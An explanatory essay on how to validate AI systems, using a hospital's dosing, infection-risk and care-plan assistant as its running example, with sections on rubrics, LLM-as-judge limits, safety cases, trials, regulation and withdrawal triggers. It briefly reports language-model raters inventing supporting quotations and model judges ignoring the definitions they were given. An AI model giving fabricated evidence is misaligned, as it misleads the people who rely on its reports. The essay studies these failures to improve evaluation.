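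Experts agree more on some other questions. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists diagnosed patients from written notes. When at least one of them diagnosed a moderate episode of recurrent depression, both did in 92 per cent of cases. For unspecified dementia, the figure was 63 per cent. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far responses soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Whether experts share a standard therefore depends on the question, so the hospital can't assume that its doctors will agree or disagree about care plans.

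### What a rubric can fix

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an output, usually with a description of what earns each mark. A hospital scoring a care plan might check whether it lists the patient's allergies, gives a date for the next appointment and explains which symptoms need urgent attention. Two doctors are more likely to agree on these narrower questions than on whether the plan is good.

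*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) offers an unusually direct comparison of agreement on narrow and broad questions. Caban and three language models applied the same written criteria to 55 papers related to the evaluation of AI agents. The paper reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question about each paper | Alpha |
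|---|---|
| Which agreement statistic did it report, if any? | 0.83 |
| Did that statistic suit the study? | 0.54 |
| What kind of measurement scale did it use? | 0.53 |
| How had the researchers organised the raters? | 0.37 |

The raters agreed well when the paper contained the answer, but much less when they had to interpret it. Their estimates of the share of papers that used an unsuitable statistic, an incomplete one or none ranged from 61 to 84 per cent. Three of the four raters were language models, so people might have done better on the questions that required interpretation. The models also supplied quotations to support their answers, but 8 to 10 per cent of those quotations did not appear in the papers.

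Many questions in rubrics for professional work require interpretation. *EuroExec* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, with human experts judging the models' answers. The paper acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different scores. Adding newer models also becomes difficult once the original experts are unavailable, because a new panel's scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

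Evaluators who agree on every criterion may still disagree about which answer is better overall. Suppose two doctors both give plan A 9 out of 10 for safety and 4 for practicality, and plan B 7 for safety and 8 for practicality. A doctor who weights the two criteria equally prefers plan B, by 7.5 to 6.5. A doctor who gives safety three times the weight prefers plan A, by 7.75 to 7.25. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose the weights, and the doctors' agreement on the scores doesn't show that the choice is right.

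A rubric can also leave out something important, which is Messick's worry about tests that are too narrow. The hospital can measure how consistently its doctors apply a rubric, but it needs evidence of construct validity to find out whether the criteria capture what makes a plan good.

### Language models as judges

Doctors' time is expensive, and a language model can read thousands of care plans overnight, so developers often use one model to judge another's outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes model judges that score a single answer and others that choose the better of two.

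Models used as judges have known biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies in which models favoured their own outputs, preferred longer answers and answers with lists regardless of quality, and changed their choices when the order of the options changed. Developers can correct for each bias they know about, but can't be sure they have found them all.

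A judge may also ignore part of its rubric. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment in which Alloula and colleagues gave judges altered definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5 per cent on average. Their verdicts largely followed the idea of safety they had learned in training. A hospital that wrote its own definition of a safe plan could therefore get verdicts based on the judge's definition instead.

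High overall agreement between a judge and human labels can hide failures on the cases that matter most. In a small test, Reynolds had a judge grade 54 responses and showed it the expected behaviour for each. The judge agreed with Reynolds's labels between 67 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on what it was grading, but it matched none of the labels for responses that Reynolds considered risky or only partly successful. Those labels were rare, so a judge that always gave the most common label would have scored about as well. The test used only 18 different items and one person's labels, so it can't show how common the problem is.

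Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.84. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, reached 0.57, and a panel of three language models reached only 0.43. The panel may have done no better than the single judge because its members shared errors, or because they were worse judges.

A model can seem to agree with experts more than they agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two experts had a kappa of 0.40 on whether responses were endorsements, while two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, which makes the average easier to agree with than either expert alone, so the higher kappas don't mean the models are better judges than the experts.

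Evaluators can also introduce shared errors when they test the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports testing a judge of software quality on 54 examples. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The judge belonged to the same model family as the AI agents whose work it assessed. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses. If the labelling model and the judge overlook the same faults, their agreement will make the judge look better than it is.

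Errors that a judge shares with the models it grades can even reverse their ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions graded against the judge's own answers. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and models A and B both get those 80 right, along with some of the other 20. The judge marks every correct answer among those 20 as wrong, so if A gets more of them right than B, A scores lower.

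| | Right answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 100 |
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so model A gains a mark for each mistake it shares with the judge, while model B loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but they can still be misranked. Dorner and colleagues also tested a real judge, Llama 3 70B, which answered 79 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Its ranking of ten leading models of 2024 differed greatly from the true one.

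### How many human verdicts a judge can save

Evaluators can correct for the judge's errors by having people check a sample of its verdicts. The hospital could have the judge assess 100,000 care plans and a panel of doctors assess 1,000 of them. It would then adjust the judge's approval rate by the average difference between the panel's verdicts and the judge's on those 1,000 plans.

Dorner and colleagues show how much work this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the panel's verdicts and the judge's. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, any unbiased method that achieves the same precision needs at least

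(1 − ρ²) × the number of panel verdicts needed without the judge

They then prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge agrees with the panel at least half the time, but no more often than the panel accepts the system's outputs. For example, if the panel accepts 90 per cent of the assistant's plans and the judge agrees with the panel on between 50 and 90 per cent of them, the judge can at best halve the number of panel verdicts a hospital needs, from 1,000 to 500.

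People have to measure the judge's errors, and when the judge errs at least as often as the assistant, its errors are about as hard to estimate as the assistant's. The judge's agreement rate doesn't determine how much work it saves either. For example, three judges assess the same 100 plans. The panel accepts 90 of the plans, and each judge agrees with the panel on exactly 90 of the 100.

| Judge's verdicts | Good plans it rejects | Bad plans it approves | Panel verdicts needed, instead of 1,000 |
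|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 5 | 5 | about 800 |
| Catches every bad plan | 10 | 0 | about 560 |

The judge that approves everything saves no work, because it gives every plan the same verdict. A supplier that advertises 90 per cent agreement with doctors could be selling any of the three judges.

The limit disappears when judging is much easier than doing the task. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could cut the number of panel verdicts needed to as little as a quarter. In their experiments, the best possible saving was below half in nearly every case. The main exception was when strong models judged a much weaker one. The experiments used models from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of model. It does assume that the panel's verdicts are correct. If another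 panel would apply a different standard, the method gives a precise estimate only of how often the first panel would accept the assistant's plans.

### Avoiding an overall verdict

Some evaluators split a task into parts and check each one, instead of asking anyone to judge the whole output. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of in one step. For a care plan, a program could compare each drug with the record, and a nurse could confirm that the appointments exist. This makes much of the plan checkable, but a narrow check can pass a wrong answer. Caban gives the example of a program that accepts any answer containing "Paris" when the question is what the capital of France is. It would always mark "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct. Even good checks on each part don't confirm that the parts make a sensible whole. Every part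 of a care plan could pass, yet a frail patient may not be able to manage 12 appointments in a fortnight.

Choosing between two plans is often easier than scoring one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* notes that absolute scores may shift more than comparisons when developers change the judge model. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for 100. Comparisons also don't show whether the better plan is good enough to use. And a panel may have no overall favourite, even if each member's ranking is consistent. If three doctors rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

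Another approach, debate, has two models argue for different answers before a judge. A doctor acting as the judge may recognise a dangerous drug interaction they would otherwise have missed when one of the models points it out. Debate works best when the judge can check the models' claims, for example by looking up the interaction. If both models overlook the interaction, the doctor may become more confident in a bad plan. When the models disagree about how to weigh a patient's safety against their independence, the arguments may help the doctor understand what is at stake, but the winning model may only have argued more persuasively.

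The hospital can also track what happens to patients when staff use the plans, ideally in a randomised trial. Outcomes are a more independent check than another opinion. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response", and another said that reassurance might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Later records might show that delay, which a rater could not detect on the day.

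*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes collecting such evidence on a large scale. A language model would score how well each AI recommendation fits the evidence and the institution's policies, and researchers would later test whether low scores correlate with bad outcomes. So far, a small trial has shown only that the model gives similar scores when it runs twice. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular. Checking the scores against outcomes could avoid this problem, as checking against blood cultures can for the infection score.

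Outcomes for many patients don't show whether one patient's plan was the best for her, because nobody can observe how she would have fared under a different plan. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes count. If one AI assistant's plans lead to slightly fewer deaths and another's lead to many more days at home, doctors can measure both differences accurately and still disagree about which assistant to use.

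## What a validation requirement can ask for

No evidence the hospital can collect removes all doubt, so anyone who requires validation has to decide how much doubt to accept. A rule can require proof that a system works, enough evidence for a stated use, or a process such as testing and review. Official texts on AI call for varying mixes of evidence and process, and none of those compared here calls for proof.

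### What official texts demand

MEASURE 2.5 of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it. NIST's definition of validation requires only "objective evidence", so "demonstrate" here does not mean "prove". According to Mukundan and colleagues, the accompanying playbook covers construct and external validity, warns about proxies for qualities such as honesty, and recommends a response when people use a system outside the conditions its evidence covers.

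The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its main testing duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management that leaves only risk that "is judged to be acceptable". Before selling a system, its provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. One such threshold might be a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which the pharmacist could establish with 299 tests without a failure.

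Article 10, on data, requires providers to attend to "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", as quoted by Davenport in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. This brings construct validity into law, although a provider could satisfy this wording with a bad assumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must also achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it.

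The Act does not set an appropriate error rate, and no single rate could suit both a spam filter and a dosing program. This leaves much to the provider's judgement, and outsiders may struggle to check the figure it declares. In their survey of public benchmark results, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. When more than one organisation reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of cases.

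These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change.

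In a 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed requiring stronger evidence for riskier uses of AI. The draft covers companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug, not software on hospital wards. The company would define the question and the model's role in answering it, then rate the risk by how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. If the evidence proved inadequate, the company could collect more or give the model less influence. This approach is close to Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose.

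The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, replaced the guidance on validating models that American banks had had since 2011. It recommends checking a model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it in use. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely. The guidance sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", though regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

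The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank owned the hospital's assistant, the guidance would cover the infection score but not the dose or the care plan. Leaving out the dose is sensible because people can check it directly. But the bank would have to design its own controls for the care plan, which is the hardest of the three to validate.

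| Text | What it requires or recommends | Kind of demand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, MEASURE 2.5 | Demonstrate validity and reliability | Evidence | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Process, including tests against set thresholds | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | "The formulation of assumptions" about data | Process | As for Article 9 |
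| AI Act, Article 15 | "An appropriate level of accuracy" | Adequate performance, declared to users | As for Article 9 |
| FDA draft of 2025 | Adequacy for the model's stated role | Evidence in proportion to risk | Draft guidance |
| US bank guidance | Assess whether models "perform as expected" | Process | Not enforceable |

### The Validity Case

Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" need a supporting argument. Mukundan and colleagues hold that no universal accuracy threshold can establish validity. The evidence needed depends on the claim, on how serious and reversible the errors are, and on the alternatives. They propose that an institution write a Validity Case for every consequential claim it makes with an AI system, including claims that staff would infer from what a screen shows. For the infection score, the hospital might proceed as follows.

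1. It states the claim. Of every 100 adults on its surgical wards with a score near 20 per cent, about 20 will develop the infection within two days if they receive the usual care.
2. It sets out the evidence, which includes blood cultures from its own patients and an account of whose outcomes are missing.
3. It lists the assumptions that could undermine the claim, for instance that the score does not depend on the portable X-ray machine, and explains how it tested each one.
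4. It limits the permitted use. Nurses may use the score to decide whom to examine first, but not to withhold antibiotics.
5. It names someone who can review a disputed case, look at the evidence, disregard the score and change the decision.
6. It decides in advance what would suspend the score, who can suspend it, and how the hospital would trace patients whom a faulty score had affected.

An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the hospital must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but there is too little evidence for it, the hospital must collect more, narrow the use or delay it. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the hospital must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions. The assessor should not let strengths in one area offset a serious weakness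 in another, so excellent accuracy at another hospital would not make up for having no local data.

The supplier has to provide evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, while the hospital has to show that this evidence applies to its wards. Mukundan and colleagues base the institution's burden on a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They argue that an employer who says a score reveals poor diligence must support that claim. Otherwise the applicant would have to disprove a statement about her character that nobody had good evidence for.

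Requiring a Validity Case is better than requiring a pass mark because it ties each piece of evidence to a use. It also requires more resources, and assessors who know the field and can resist pressure to approve. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions, and they warn that a completed template provides no assurance. They also want equivalent scrutiny of the human procedures that an AI system would replace, which keeps the requirement from favouring whatever the institution did before.

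### Safety cases, and arguments built to persuade

A safety case, as Srivastava defines it, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. It breaks an overall claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. Aviation and other hazardous industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release.

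For the hospital, the overall claim might be that the care plans are safe enough to use as drafts. Two supporting claims would be that few plans contain a serious fault and that doctors catch most of the faults. Setting out the argument this way exposes gaps that a list of test results could hide. It can also show how weak a long argument is. If a conclusion needs ten premises, and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50 per cent.

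The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They start from the conclusion and look for support, so the document may be persuasive without having tested the conclusion. Something like this happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

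Mayo's idea of severe testing suggests giving little weight to evidence that would have looked good even if the system were unsafe. It also helps to have someone with no stake in approval argue against it, with access to the same data.

Safeguards need this treatment too. Srivastava separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and would credit a safeguard only when evidence shows that it works under realistic failures. Suppose one care plan in 100 contains a serious fault and doctors catch 90 per cent of these faulty plans. Then one seriously faulty plan reaches a patient for every 1,000 produced. If doctors get used to good plans and start skimming, they may catch only half, and the figure rises to five in 1,000 even though the software has not changed.

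The hospital should therefore test the premise that "a doctor reviews every plan". It could plant faults in 100 plans without telling the doctors which ones, and remove any faults they miss before the plans are used. If the doctors caught the faults in 90 plans, their true detection rate would probably be between about 82 and 95 per cent.

### What a randomised trial establishes

Randomised trials can test whether using an AI system improves results, which neither accuracy figures nor safety arguments can settle. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system, then compare the results. Because chance alone decides who gets access, a large enough difference between the groups is good evidence that access caused it, even if the researchers don't know how the model works.

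*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways such a trial can still mislead. People in the control group may use AI without permission. Suppose a system raises the share of correct diagnoses from 60 to 70 per cent. If a fifth of the doctors in the control group secretly use it, that group will average 62 per cent, and the trial will show a gain of 8 points instead of 10. The supplier may also update the model halfway through, so that the result is an average over two versions. The guidelines recommend keeping the same model version throughout and checking whether participants follow the rules.

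The guidelines also set a strict standard of proof for new causal claims. If AI made no difference, a result at least as extreme as the one observed should occur less than 0.5 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 5 per cent. Meeting this standard with the same chance of detecting a real effect typically requires about 70 per cent more participants, so the proposed PHREND trial would need about 2,340 patients in each arm instead of 1,380. The larger sample may be reasonable before a country changes how it treats a disease, but a similar increase would be excessive for a hospital choosing between two ways of drafting letters.

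A trial's result also applies only to the outcome it measures. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a trial in which AI summaries save doctors time. That result doesn't show that the summaries keep the meaning of the record. In a field experiment that they cite, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. Those with a general-purpose version did better than the control group during practice but worse once they had to work without it, so a trial that measured only practice would have missed the harm. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided it.

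A validation result applies to the combination of model, people and routine that was tested. If doctors in a trial corrected the AI's mistakes, their patients' good outcomes do not show that the AI could work alone. People may also do poorly with a model that performs well by itself. Mukundan and colleagues cite a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well by themselves, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their ordinary sources. Some users left out important information, and some did not follow good advice.

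### Better than doctors on simulated cases

Evaluators can compare a diagnostic system with physicians without testing it on patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

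These differences are large, and the format makes them more informative than exam results. An exam question that supplies every relevant finding doesn't test whether a model can choose what to ask, which MAI-DxO had to do. The emergency cases also show that its advantage extends beyond rare, puzzling cases. But the patients were simulated, so the evaluation couldn't measure whether patients recover or die, and several claims that a hospital might want to make need other evidence.

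| Claim | What supports it, or would |
|---|---|
| MAI-DxO diagnoses these simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians | The study |
| It is also more accurate on more typical emergency cases | The study, for simulated cases |
| Doctors diagnose better with it than without it | A trial that randomly gives doctors access |
| Patients do better when their doctors use it | A trial with patients that measures recovery, missed illnesses and harm from unnecessary tests |
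| It can diagnose patients safely without a doctor | A trial of that arrangement, with safeguards |

A regulator could reasonably use the study to approve a trial with patients, and a doctor could reasonably consult the system about a case she could not solve. The result is worth taking seriously even though no patients took part. But it does not justify replacing doctors, because the study did not test what happens when real patients describe their symptoms badly or ignore advice.

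### Validation before explanation

A trial can show that an opaque system helps people, which raises the question of whether rules should require explanations at all. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators have focused too much on making AI explainable and should make validation central. They cite research in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations or to accept advice without checking it. Explaining a complex model can also be expensive or make it less accurate, and testing its outputs is often more practical.

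They sort systems into four groups by whether each system is valid and whether people can explain it. A system that is explainable but not yet valid might be suitable for a supervised experiment, and a valid but opaque one for diagnosis. A system that is neither valid nor explainable is the most dangerous, because it makes mistakes that nobody can trace.

This is persuasive about priorities. A clear explanation doesn't help the patient if the predictions are wrong. Explaining the computation also can't establish what an output means, as the hiring example showed.

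But the scheme treats a system as either valid or invalid, when validity depends on what is claimed about the system and where it is used. The infection model that recognised the portable X-ray machine would have looked valid and opaque at its first hospital until an explanation exposed the fault. Explanations are therefore one source of evidence for validation, if someone has tested their accuracy.

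People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to challenge it. An applicant can't correct an error about a gap in her employment if nobody tells her that the gap mattered, and the system's average accuracy doesn't show whether it judged her correctly. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel accept that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and would require explanations where they are affordable and useful. They leave open how far anyone can assess the validity of systems that keep changing. A sensible rule would require evidence of a system's performance before anyone relies on it, and would also require reasons for any decision that an affected person may want to contest.

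### Why incident reports are not test results

Once a system is in use, rules often require its operator to report failures. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against treating these reports as a measure of the system's quality. Their main example is driverless cars. California required companies testing such cars to report each disengagement, meaning any time the automated system gave up control or a human driver took over. People have used the figures to rank companies, although the state did not design them for that. A company testing on quiet roads will tend to have fewer disengagements than one testing in a crowded city centre, even if its software is worse.

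A federal order separately requires companies to report crashes. Some reports are incomplete, and several may describe the same crash. They also don't include the miles driven, so a company may report more crashes just because it has more cars on the road. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers are more informative because they divide crashes by miles and try to compare driving in the same places.

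Hospitals could make the same mistake with incident reports. Suppose two hospitals use different dosing assistants, and staff report the errors they notice.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported errors | 40 | 10 |
| Doses | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Reported error rate | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors that staff report | 20% | 100% |
| True error rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Assistant B looks better on the number of reports, worse on the reported rate, and better again after adjusting for the share of errors that staff report. In practice, finding that share requires a separate check, such as an audit of randomly chosen doses. If a hospital punished staff for reporting errors, its record would soon look excellent because staff would report few of them.

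Lin and colleagues propose writing an "evaluation contract" before anyone interprets such data. It would state the claim, the outcome that represents it, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how staff record events, the basis for comparison, and who controls the data. Hospitals need to plan this before they switch a system on, because they may be unable to recover a missing count of doses later. The operator often has both the most complete records and the strongest interest in a good result, so Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits and independent replication where possible. Their proposal is conceptual, and they do not argue against incident reports, which remain useful for finding faults.

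### When to stop using a system

Performance can drift as patients and practice change, so permission to rely on a system should include conditions for withdrawing it. The hospital should set these in advance, before anyone has poor results to excuse. Some triggers are events, such as a new model version or a new group of patients. Others depend on counts, and for these the hospital must choose between more false alarms and slower detection.

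Suppose a panel reads 300 randomly chosen care plans a month, and the hospital has accepted a serious fault in 1 per cent of plans. At that rate, the panel expects to find about three faulty plans a month. The table gives the chance that each of three possible triggers goes off in the first month after the true rate rises to 3 per cent.

| Suspend if the panel finds at least | False alarms if the rate is still 1% | Chance of detecting a rate of 3% within a month |
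|---|---|---|
| 6 faults | About once a year | 88% |
| 8 faults | About once in 7 years | 68% |
| 10 faults | Less than once in 70 years | 41% |

If a suspension only means that doctors write plans themselves for a week, the hospital can tolerate a false alarm every year and should choose the first trigger. If a suspension would close a service, the second may be better, combined with a closer look at any month with six or seven faults. Neither trigger suits faults that kill patients, because the hospital should stop and investigate after one such case.

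Mukundan and colleagues add that someone must have the authority to suspend the system, and that limits on its use must appear in the software and in staff routines, not only in a technical document. They would also monitor how often staff override the system and whether failures concentrate in particular groups. When a fault is systematic, the hospital should reconsider every similar case. For example, if a software update had wrongly lowered infection scores for a month, the hospital would have to find and check on the patients who scored low during that month.

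For the assistant as a whole, the hospital would need three separate permissions, because its outputs support different claims.

| | Drug dose | Infection score | Care plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The dose follows from the approved formula and the latest recorded weight | On these wards, predicted risks match how often patients develop the infection | The plan agrees with the record and is good enough for a doctor to use as a draft |
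| Evidence needed | A check of every dose by a separate program, and pharmacists' approval of the formula for named groups of patients | A local study with at least 100 to 200 infections, using blood cultures as well as diagnoses | Doctors' review of a random sample against the hospital's written standard, and a test with planted faults |
| Permitted reliance | Staff may give doses that pass to patients in those groups; a pharmacist handles the rest | Nurses may decide whom to examine first and when to order a culture, but may not withhold antibiotics because of a low score | A doctor reads, corrects and signs every plan |
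| Trigger for withdrawal | A wrong dose passes the check, or the formula, the checker or the record format changes | Infections fall outside the range set in advance, or the hospital changes the model, its X-ray machines or its patient groups | Serious faults reach the monthly limit, doctors miss too many planted faults, or the supplier changes the model |
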